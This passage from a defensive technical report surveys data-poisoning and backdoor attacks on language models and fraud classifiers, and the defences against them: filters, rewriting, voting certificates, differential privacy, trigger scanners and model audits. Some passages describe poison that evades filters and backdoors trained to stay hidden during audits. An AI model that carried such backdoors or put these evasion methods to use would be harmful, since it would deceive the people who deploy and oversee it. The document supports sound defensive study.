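Zhao and colleagues' own filter avoids this guess. It calculates how training on one sample would change the model's output layer, then measures how evenly that change is spread over its 16 main directions. The score is −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ / ln 16, where *p*ⱼ is the share of the change in direction *j*. It is close to 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 have equal shares. Zhao and colleagues assume that a poisoned sample teaches the model both the ordinary task and the backdoor, which spreads the change more evenly.

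In their main tests, where 10% of the samples were poisoned, the filter caught every poisoned sample. It kept 97% of the examples in datasets with no poison. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, so the bank's 40,000 examples would take 13 to 33 minutes if they were similarly short. These results are impressive, but every attack taught the model to add the same malicious link to its answers, and a backdoor that changes answers less conspicuously could be harder to find. The lowest poisoned share they tested was 1%, which would be 400 of the bank's examples.

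### Asking another language model

A firm can also give each sample to a second language model with a list of warning signs and delete the samples it rates as suspicious. This assumes that the harm is visible in the meaning of the text. When Draganov and colleagues tried it on the backdoor with the invented word, the reviewing model caught every poisoned sample but also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. At that rate, it would flag about 3,100 of the bank's examples.

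Subtler poison is harder for a language model to recognise. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a language-model reviewer and three anomaly detectors on fine-tuning examples designed to make a model leak private data. Most configurations found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of 38%. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models which of Poison Fountain's documents contained errors. The models' agreement with human reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The human reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

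Checking facts against a trusted list is more reliable than asking for a general opinion. For example, the bank can guard against the fraudster's phone number with a short program that extracts every phone number and web address from the 40,000 answers and compares them with the bank's own. This catches a false number even when the sentence around it sounds natural, unless the attacker disguises the number, such as by spelling it out in words.

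### What to do with ten thousand alarms

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. If 250 of one million documents are poisoned, a filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 238 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 238 | 9,997 | 10,235 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 989,753 | 989,765 |

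Only 2.3% of the flagged documents are poisoned. Reviewing all the flagged documents at two minutes each would take 341 hours, and could leave the data less safe than deleting them. If the reviewer recognises half of the poisoned documents and restores everything else, about 119 poisoned documents go back into the training data, in addition to the 12 that the filter missed.

Deleting all 10,235 flagged documents removes about 1% of the data and leaves 12 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 250 that planted a simple backdoor in the 2025 pretraining experiment. This is worthwhile for ordinary web pages, because a developer has plenty of similar ones. If the filter still caught 95% of poisoned documents, an attacker who expected it would have to place 5,000 for 250 to get through.

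The number of alarms is weak evidence of whether an attack took place. If the data contained no poison, the same filter would still flag 10,000 documents, so the attack adds only 235. To notice the difference, the firm would have to know that the filter's normal false-alarm rate is 1.00% rather than 1.02%.

Combining filters can help. If a second filter had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, both would flag about 226 poisoned documents and 100 clean ones, few enough to read. In practice, though, different filters often flag the same clean documents. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that compares several signals. On image datasets without poison, it still removed clean examples, including some that several signals had ranked as suspicious.

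Deletion does more harm when the false alarms are concentrated in rare cases. Suppose a filter flags 400 clean examples in the bank's support data, again only 1%. If 120 of them come from the 200 chats with bereaved customers, deleting them removes 60% of the bank's examples of a situation where a bad reply is especially hurtful. Fraud data has the same problem. Real frauds are rare and unusual, so an outlier filter may delete the examples the model most needs.

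The bank should therefore count the flagged examples by topic and label before deleting any. It can delete those from common topics and read those from rare ones. Reading the 120 bereavement chats would take four hours.

A firm should measure its filter's catch rate instead of trusting a published one. For example, it could add 100 harmless marked examples to a trial copy of the dataset and count how many the filter flags. If the filter flags 95, the true rate for examples of that kind is probably between 89% and 98%. The test provides no evidence about other kinds of poison.

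### Poison that looks like ordinary data

Draganov and colleagues tested poisoned fine-tuning data that seems to have no visible sign for a filter to detect. It looks like ordinary short answers to everyday questions, but a model trained on it comes to favour a chosen person, country or religion. None of the 11 data-level defences they tried, including a control that deleted 10% of the data at random, reliably stopped the attack. The word-frequency checks and language-model reviewers flagged less than 6% of the poisoned samples, even when the researchers told the reviewers exactly how the attack worked.

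The table gives the share of 50 test questions on which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini named the attacker's choice as its favourite.

| Defence applied to the data | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Fully informed language-model reviewer | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
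| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on real poisoned samples | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The researchers describe the reductions from paraphrasing as marginal, but paraphrasing more than halved the attack's success for three of the four targets here. The increase for the United Kingdom could be chance, since there were only 50 questions. Still, a firm could hardly use a model that outputs the attacker's choice a quarter or half of the time.

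By default, every sample in these datasets was poisoned. This makes the test very hard for clustering and spectral signatures, which are designed to detect a poisoned minority among clean samples. Even after 6% of the data is deleted, every remaining sample is poisoned. The result therefore matters most to a firm that buys a whole dataset from one supplier it has no independent reason to trust.

It is weaker evidence about a few bad samples in mixed data, because the attack's success depended on the percentage of samples that were poisoned. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked about as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, and both were 40% poisoned. This is the opposite of the 250-document result, perhaps because ordinary data also influences which countries or people a model favours. A contractor who writes 500 of the bank's 40,000 examples controls only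 1.25% of the data, so this attack would probably be much weaker if the contractor tried it.

Draganov and colleagues recommend adding provenance checks and audits of the finished model to data filters.

### Rewriting the data instead of filtering it

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, have a language model rewrite every sample before fine-tuning, so they don't need to use a filter to identify the poisoned ones. For each sample, their software finds the three most similar texts in a trusted collection, gives them to the model as examples of safe writing, and instructs it to rephrase the sample without any malicious content. The method assumes that rewording removes the harmful part of a sample and keeps the useful part.

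The tests covered five backdoor attacks on four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests. Each dataset had 800 samples, half of them poisoned. Rewriting reduced the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the trusted examples reduced it only to 40.2%, and plain paraphrasing only to 41.0%.

The trusted examples made a bigger difference against poison without a trigger. In these tests, 2% of 5,000 samples were openly harmful, and the resulting models complied with 69% of harmful requests on average. Plain paraphrasing reduced this only to 62%, but rewriting with trusted examples reduced it to 31%. The average was 13% before the attack, so models trained on the rewritten data were still considerably less safe.

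In a timed test of one attack, rewriting increased the total time for preparing the data, training and testing by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Rewriting 800 samples took 1.1 minutes, so the bank's 40,000 would take about an hour on the same hardware. Rewriting a clean dataset before training left the models' average scores on seven general benchmarks unchanged or slightly higher.

Those benchmarks don't test whether rewriting preserves a firm's own facts. A rewriting model might change "a €12 fee" to "a small fee", or tone down a customer's account of a scam because it reads like malicious text. The bank can check for the first problem by comparing the numbers and names in each example before and after rewriting.

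Draganov and colleagues present an attack that survives paraphrasing, while Halloran and Bhatt present rewriting as an effective defence. The two studies seem to conflict, but their settings differ in several ways.

| | Draganov and colleagues | Halloran and Bhatt |
|---|---|---|
| What the poison looks like | Ordinary short answers | Harmful content |
| What the model learns | To favour a person, country or religion | To comply with harmful requests |
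| Poisoned share | 100% by default | 50% with triggers, 2% without |
| Average success before and after plain paraphrasing | 60% to 33% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 75% to 41% with triggers, 69% to 62% without |

Plain paraphrasing cut average attack success by about 45% both for GPT-4.1 Mini and for the backdoors with triggers. The two teams draw different conclusions from these similar results because one emphasises how much of the attack remained and the other emphasises how much the defence removed.

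Neither study tested whether the trusted examples would also help against poison that looks ordinary. There is reason to doubt it, because the rewriting model would find nothing harmful to remove, and the trusted examples might look much like the poisoned ones. On present evidence, rewriting is worth its modest cost for data that may contain openly harmful material, but it doesn't make an untrusted supplier's dataset safe.

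Rewriting the data also gives attackers a new way in, because someone who tampered with the rewriting model could poison every sample that passes through it, which is the whole dataset. The bank should check where that model came from as carefully as it checks the model it is training. It should also keep the original examples and their hashes, because an investigator who has only the rewritten versions may be unable to work out which contractor wrote the poison.

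## Training so that a few bad samples cannot decide the result

Even a good filter misses some poison, and the one in the earlier example let 12 of 250 poisoned documents through. The bank can therefore also train its models so that a dozen bad samples cannot determine an answer. Some training methods come with a robustness certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change unless an attacker poisons more than a stated number of training samples. Other methods make an attack less likely to work but don't provide this proof.

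### Partition and vote

Suppose the bank splits its fraud data into 50 separate parts, trains one model on each, and uses the majority vote. For one payment, 38 models choose "fraud" and 12 choose "legitimate". An attacker who adds or removes one training sample changes only one part, so at most one vote changes. At worst, that vote switches from "fraud" to "legitimate", which narrows the margin by two. After twelve such changes, the vote would be 26 to 24 and the result would still be "fraud", but thirteen could produce a 25–25 tie.

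If the top two answers have *a* and *b* votes, *k* changes cannot alter the result as long as *a* − *b* > 2*k*. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced this certificate. It assumes that one bad sample can completely control the model trained on it, so it holds whatever the poison looks like.

The proof holds only if a fixed rule assigns each sample to a part based on the sample's content alone, for example by hashing it. If the bank instead assigned samples to the parts in rotation, one extra sample at the start would push all the later ones into different parts and could change all 50 models. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seeds.

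Altering a sample counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. Twelve changes therefore cover only six altered payments. A false label counts as only one change if the bank assigns payments to parts by a transaction number that labellers can't edit, because the relabelled payment then stays in its part.

The guarantee also applies if the data is already poisoned, which matters because the bank never knows whether its data is clean. If somebody has added up to 12 poisoned samples, a 38–12 vote proves that the clean data would have produced the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong.

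A dishonest labeller with hundreds of payments spread over the parts could still sway every model. The bank could instead put everything from one labeller into the same part, so that each labeller can change only one vote, however many payments they poison. The certificate then covers a number of dishonest labellers instead of a number of poisoned samples. The bank needs at least as many labellers as parts, and intruders must not be able to edit the record of who labelled each payment.

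Voting also protects against backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), provided that the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. But the bank has to count the votes on each incoming payment, because a wide margin on ordinary test payments doesn't show what the margin would be on a payment that contains the trigger.

### The cost of a wide margin

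To resist 250 changes, the winning answer needs a margin of at least 501 votes, since 250 changes can close a gap of 500. That takes 501 models if they all agree, and 835 if they typically split 80% to 20%. With 40,000 training examples, each of the 835 models would learn from about 48.

Levine and Feizi's results show how accuracy changes when each model has less data. The fifth column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed with half the test images still correctly classified and certified. The last column is the training time per model multiplied by the number of models.

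| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
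| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None | 5 hours |

Digits are easy enough to learn from 20 examples, so splitting the data into thousands of parts reduces accuracy only slightly. For the photographs, using more models weakened the certificate, because the predictions of models trained on so few images vary too much to produce a wide margin. Ordinary neural networks classified more than 90% of these photographs correctly. Even the 50-model version, which could resist nine changes in 50,000, was about 20 points less accurate.

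Later work improved the method without removing this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by reusing each sample in several models in a planned way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests a limit on any defence. If the most efficient learning method needs *n* clean samples to get an answer right, a defence with *N* samples can tolerate only on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones, and voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit. If the bank's task takes 500 samples to learn, a defence with 40,000 samples could tolerate roughly 80 poisoned ones. The most promising way to tolerate more is therefore to start from a model that needs fewer samples to learn the task.

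Levine and Feizi had already seen this effect in a version that defends only against false labels. All the models in this version shared features learned from the unlabelled photographs, which the researchers assumed were clean. A vote of 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels.

### Certificates in 2026

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, question whether a firm needs so many models. The usual certificate assumes that one false label can flip a model's vote. They instead calculate how many false labels it would take to flip each model's vote, and from that the fewest an attacker needs to change the overall result. On the small photographs, ten models tolerated a median of 219 false labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models.

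That result holds only for one heavily regularised kind of model. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models had tolerated 392 false labels on the same dataset six years earlier. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks and approximate for real ones. Still, a firm that can calculate how robust each model is may not need to train hundreds.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify a model's answers against an attacker who alters both the training images and the image the model later classifies. They train each model on a random sample of the data and add random noise to the images. In a test of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, more than 45% of answers were correct and certified when 2% of the training images were poisoned. An earlier method that added noise without sampling could certify essentially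 nothing once more than 0.5% were poisoned.

For the digits, this required training 10,000 models. The certificate also covers only small changes to each image, up to roughly the equivalent of turning one black pixel white. The small white square in Khan and Abusager's backdoor experiment would probably exceed that limit. This is good progress on the theory, but I don't expect a bank to train 10,000 fraud models to get such a certificate.

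### Extending certificates to language models

Voting is harder with language models because two good answers rarely match word for word. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) began with a task where answers do match, choosing the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a model with about a billion parameters. Each copy kept the original parameters and learned a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, from its 100 examples. Training and setting up all 500 took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

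For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a different tool. That is nearly the maximum possible with 500 models. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. The paper doesn't compare this with one model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown.

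Each answer took 150 seconds on one processor instead of 0.3. Using more processors can shorten the delay, but the amount of computing stays the same. A bank would need about 42 processor-hours a day to make 1,000 such decisions. Adapting only the model's last three layers made answers about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes.

For longer text, the models can vote on one token at a time. Changing one token alters the context for all later ones, so the guarantee lasts only until the first token an attacker could change. With 20 models fine-tuned on people's preferences between answers, simple voting guaranteed about the first six tokens against one changed training example, and on average half a token or less against nine. Ghitu and Wicker also certify that an attacker can't force a *particular* harmful phrase, which is a weaker guarantee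 but often a more useful one. Against nine changed examples, their basic method ruled out the first token of the harmful answer for 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model.

Voting can help even where the certificate no longer applies. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen topic or brand, the 20-model vote did better than a single model in every comparison. In the single model's worst case, the attack's success rate was 48.9%, compared with 5.7% for the vote. However, the single model trained for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 for only 250, so shorter training may explain part of the improvement.

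Dilution may also explain some of it. If the bank spread one contractor's 500 examples over 20 parts, each model would see about 25, fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a simple backdoor during fine-tuning. A contractor who knew the assignment rule could write examples that all landed in 11 of the 20 parts, about 45 in each, and perhaps win the vote. The bank should therefore mix a secret key into the hash that assigns the examples.

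None of this protects against a backdoor in the supplier's original model. All 500 copies would inherit the backdoor and could vote unanimously for the attacker's answer, giving it the strongest possible certificate.

### Averaging updates from several firms

Federated learning lets several banks train one fraud model together without pooling their customers' data. Each bank trains the model on its own payments and sends its proposed changes to the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages the proposals, applies the result and starts another round.

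An ordinary average lets a single dishonest bank shift the result by any amount. Suppose five honest banks propose changes of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14 to one parameter. The table shows the result when attackers take over the banks with the highest values and make each one propose 5.00. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest proposals and averages the other three.

| Rule | No attackers | One | Two | Three |
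|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.12 | 1.09 | 2.07 | 3.04 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.74 | 3.37 |
| Median | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 5.00 |

The trimmed mean fails once there are more attackers than it trims from one end, and the median fails once attackers are the majority. A patient attacker can also stay within the normal range. If the fifth bank proposed 0.05 instead of 0.14, the median would fall only from 0.12 to 0.11, but such small shifts could add up over hundreds of rounds.

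Robust averaging also discards unusual proposals from honest banks. The first bank to meet a new kind of scam may propose a large change because its data is different, and the median will discard that change until other banks have lost money too. To protect privacy, the banks could encrypt their proposals so that the server sees only the total, as SCRAM does with losses, but then the server couldn't pick out the extremes. The banks would need more elaborate cryptography to have both protections.

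### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy, which hides individuals' data in published statistics, can also limit how much a poisoned sample changes a model. In the usual method, the training software calculates how each sample would change the model and shrinks any change above a fixed limit. A change 40 times the limit, for example, is cut down to the limit. The software then adds random noise to the combined change before applying it to the model.

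In its strict form, the guarantee is that changing one sample can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. Changing *k* samples can multiply it by at most e^(*k*ε). Suppose clean training has a 0.1% chance of producing a fraud model that approves a particular theft. The table shows the highest probability the guarantee allows after poisoning.

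| Poisoned samples | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 14.8% |
| 10 | 0.27% | No limit |
| 50 | 14.8% | No limit |
| 70 | No limit | No limit |

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a limit of this kind and then tested it by attacking simple private models. Their attacks worked when they poisoned enough samples, but did less damage than the theory allowed. The protection may therefore be better than the table suggests, although an attack they didn't try might come closer to the limit.

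*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives tighter limits and extends them to attackers who also alter the input at test time. Certifying a prediction this way still requires training many models to estimate how often they give each answer.

Differential privacy can severely reduce a model's accuracy. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), researchers used it to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 mathematics problems, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell by 67% to 91%, depending on the setting. They were studying data theft, not poisoning, and accuracy may fall more on mathematics than on routine letters. A bank that already needs differential privacy to protect customers also gets some resistance to poisoning, but the loss of accuracy would be hard to justify for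 that resistance alone.

### Measures without a guarantee

A firm can train on its least trusted data first and its most trusted data last, since backdoors tend to fade with further clean training. *TARE* (2026) gave a language model a backdoor with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, then tried 17 ways of continuing its training on clean data. Among those that removed the backdoor, the smallest loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 5.43 points. Six milder ones lowered the score by 2.88 to 4.38 points and still left the attack working 44% to 96% of the time. A short final round on trusted data could therefore lower the model's quality and leave the backdoor in place.

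The order of the data now needs protection too. An intruder who can't add examples might still move poisoned ones to the end, so the bank's signed list should record the order of the examples as well as their hashes.

The bank can also limit the influence of poisoned examples by making fewer passes over untrusted data, which takes less computing. If it trains on its contractors' examples three times, 100 poisoned examples have 300 chances to influence the model, and a single pass cuts that to 100. The evidence for this is indirect. Souly and colleagues found that attackers needed more poisoned samples when the learning rate was lower, and fewer passes should work in a similar way. The model will also learn less from rare but genuine examples, so the bank should check the model's performance on those before settling on one pass.

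Adversarial training adds attacks to the model's training. To defend against false labels, for example, the software flips the labels that would do the most damage and trains the model to perform well anyway. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that such defences often rely on rules of thumb and have failed against attackers who adapt to them. Adversarial training is especially poorly suited to backdoors, because the bank would have to guess what kind of trigger the attacker will use.

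### When a firm only fine-tunes a supplier's model

Most firms fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained, and their options depend on whether they have its files. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences applied during training generally need full access to the model. A firm that uploads data to a supplier's fine-tuning service controls little more than the data and a few settings.

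| Method | Firm has the model's files | Firm uses the supplier's service |
|---|---|---|
| Partition and vote | Practical for short answers, with one adapter per part | Possible with several separate jobs, but a certificate needs repeatable training |
| Robust averaging | Only when training with other firms | Not normally available |
| Differential privacy | Available, at a high cost in accuracy | Only if the supplier offers it |
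| Trusted data last | Yes | Only if the service keeps the order or allows a second round |
| Fewer passes | Yes | Often a setting |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Limited to adding examples to the upload |

All of these methods limit the harm from the firm's own fine-tuning data. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested defences across stages and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely works against attacks from another. Careful fine-tuning can't make up for a supplier's poisoned pretraining data.

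The bank's fraud model suits partition and vote best because it gives yes-or-no answers and takes little computing power to run 50 times. When the vote is close, the bank can send the payment to an employee. For the support model, the bank could put trusted examples last in training and limit the number of passes over the data. It could save voting for decisions such as whether to cancel a card, where a wrong answer does the most harm and there are few possible answers to vote on.

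## Testing a finished model for hidden behaviour

Robust training can't remove a backdoor that arrived in the supplier's model, so the bank also has to test the finished model before anyone relies on it. Khan and Abusager showed with backdoored image classifiers that ordinary accuracy tests aren't enough, because typical inputs don't contain the trigger.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a similar result in small language models. The models learned to agree with a user's wrong answer to a factual question whenever the prompt started with a certain two-word phrase, but they still answered about 88% of other prompts correctly.

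Standard benchmarks have the same weakness. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy on four benchmarks differed by at most about 2.5% from that of models trained on the same data without the poison. Scores on one benchmark, a test of truthfulness, moved by up to 10%. *ToxScreen* suggests watching for such shifts, but a firm has no unpoisoned version of its model to compare with. Backdoors that steered the model's opinions also raised the truthfulness score, which a firm would probably take for an improvement.

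### What 3,000 good answers prove

Suppose the bank draws 3,000 customer questions at random and the support model answers all of them acceptably. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is 0.1%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 questions of this kind. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests.

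Testing a model on randomly chosen customer messages doesn't show a bank how the model responds to a trigger phrase missing from the sample. If a phrase occurs in one customer message in a million, 3,000 random messages have a 0.3% chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the phrase can type it at any time.

Testers cannot find a hidden trigger by trying every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 100,000^5, or 10^25, five-word phrases, and testing them at a million a second would take about 300 billion years. That count also leaves out many triggers, since Li and colleagues list topics, long text templates and cues in other languages among the known kinds.

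The bank therefore needs tests that look for signs of a backdoor without trying every input. The choice depends on what access it has.

| Test | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier model | Both models, often with the probabilities they give to each token | The earlier model is clean |
| Trigger reconstruction | The model's files | The model reveals its trigger, or the trigger is short enough to search for |
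| Inspection of internals | The model's files, plus known examples of triggers or poisoned models | The new backdoor resembles the known ones |
| Automated questioning | The ability to send prompts | The behaviour shows up without the trigger, or the questioner happens to use it |

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that someone who downloads a model can only send it inputs and read its outputs. This is too pessimistic for a bank with technical staff, because the download includes the model's parameters, which they can inspect. The assumption fits a firm that uses a supplier's online service.

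### Comparing the model with an earlier one

The bank can send the same prompts to its fine-tuned model and the supplier's original, then look for differences that the fine-tuning shouldn't have caused. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) automates this. Its first stage looks for the poisoned task and needs only each model's five most likely tokens at each position.

The method depends on the auditor including the poisoned task in a list of possible tasks. If the bank lists only cards, loans and fees, it may miss a poisoned answer about a dead customer's account. The comparison also won't show any backdoor that was already in the supplier's original, because both models will contain it.

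An attacker who controls the training can also hide the difference. Hughes and colleagues trained models to misbehave on prompts with the trigger and to match the original model as closely as possible on all others. In the three smaller models they tried, backdoors that made answers negative still worked on about 68% of prompts with the trigger and appeared on 3% without it. Backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests worked only 9% of the time, compared with 39% for ordinary poisoning. The largest model lost about half its score on some benchmarks. Someone who uploads a finished model to a public repository could use this technique, but a contractor who only writes training examples couldn't.

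### Reconstructing the trigger

Microsoft researchers have developed a scanner that tries to make a model reveal its own trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it picks words.
2. Collect strings that recur in the output.
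3. Put each string in front of ordinary prompts and score it on three signs of a trigger. The model largely ignores the link between the string and the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ from its usual ones.
4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them causes the suspected harm.

The method works because models tend to memorise their poisoned examples. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the text produced in step 1, depending on the type of test model. The scanner can also work with only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

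The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that repeated a hostile sentence when the trigger appeared in their input, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On 12 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it found 83% of the backdoors, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier methods. In most of the cases it missed, the leaked text probably contained the trigger, but the scanner lost it in step 2 or 3.

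These are good results, but they cover a narrow range of attacks. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and the same hostile sentence, so the 88% detection rate is for a single backdoor. The researchers poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, whereas one of the bank's contractors writes only 1.25% of the bank's examples, which a model might memorise much less. There were no false alarms in 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

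Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method requires no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates, but step 4 used a different check for each harm, looking for similar answers to unrelated questions to detect the hostile sentence and using a code analysis tool to detect insecure code. A bank worried about false phone numbers would have to add its own check. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research more modestly, as groundwork for a practical scanner.

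Triggers based on meaning are harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test used a single sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it isn't a full trial of the scanner. Still, the result fits Bullwinkel and colleagues' warning that they focused on fixed phrases.

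Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to find the trigger that causes it, where the trigger is based on meaning. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Searching for short triggers

For very short triggers, a firm can try a long list of candidates. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens and tried each one on about 150 prompts. The trigger produced the bad behaviour more often than any other token in 14 of 28 tests and ranked in the top three in 17.

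The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and knew where in the prompt to place it. The result therefore shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. The bank could try each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 on its own, since that takes only 15 million short answers, but trying every pair of tokens would take 1.5 trillion.

Three methods that improve a phrase step by step, instead of working through a list, never found the trigger. They found jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. Some models were so easy to jailbreak that the trigger hardly stood out. In one, the median random token got harmful answers to 53% of requests. In another, 344 tokens worked better than the trigger. Also measuring how strongly each candidate affects the link between the model's parameters and its refusals removed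 most of these false positives.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. A model that breaks its rules after a random word shouldn't be cancelling cards for the bank, whether an attacker or careless training caused the fault.

### Inspecting the model's internals

A probe is a simple classifier used to distinguish prompts with a trigger from prompts without one, based on a model's internal representations. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of probes on 40 language models. The report covers TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that didn't, a typical probe scored the first higher about 99% of the time, though the average was 93.5%.

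The probes' accuracy depended on the attacker's design. They ranked 99.8% of pairs correctly when the harmful text came straight after the trigger, but 86.5% when it could come anywhere later in the answer. These figures slightly overstate the probes' accuracy, because the researchers chose the best layer of each model after seeing the test results.

The researchers trained these probes using prompts that contained the trigger, which the bank doesn't have. The same limit applies to *LLM Forensics* (2026), which found internal features that separated prompts with a known trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. It also found that features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might leave the backdoor working.

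Another approach is to look for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. According to Reese and colleagues, this is fast and works best on small models when the tester has reference models for comparison, but it works much less well on large ones. It may therefore suit the bank's fraud model better than its support model. The bank can train dozens of small fraud models, poison some on purpose, and use them all as the reference set.

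False alarms are a serious problem for such detectors. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) tested one that wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean classifiers it checked. Backdoored models are probably rare, so most of its alarms would be false, as with the data filters.

Some alarms are caused by a real weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. The skin-cancer detector that reacted to rulers had learned such a shortcut. An attacker can exploit a natural trojan just as well as a planted trigger, so the bank should fix it, but it shouldn't accuse a supplier of poisoning on this evidence alone.

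### Questioning by another model

Automated questioning needs the least access to the model. One language model questions the suspect model, and another reads the answers and decides whether anything seems wrong. Draganov and colleagues trained models on poisoned data that had passed every filter they tried, then audited those models. The plain version of their attack made a model favour Ronald Reagan. In the backdoor version, the model favoured Catholicism only when the prompt referred to Reagan.

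The simplest audit worked best. It consisted of four direct questions, such as "What's your favorite thing?" and "Who or what is your loyalty towards?". The table shows how often the judging model flagged something suspicious.

| Audited model | Plain attack | Attack behind a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 0% |
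| Unpoisoned Gemma 3 (control) | 30% | 10% |

Questioning caught the plain attack every time, but it had a 30% false-alarm rate. It did much worse on three of the four models when the attack needed a trigger to activate it, which is to be expected because none of the questions mentioned Reagan.

Gemma is the exception, and it is the only model in the table with its own clean version to compare against. The judge flagged the backdoored Gemma 80% of the time and the clean one 10% of the time, so the training had apparently changed its ordinary answers too. But the judge never identified a backdoor, and its explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. A bank in this position would have received a correct warning without being able to tell what had caused it.

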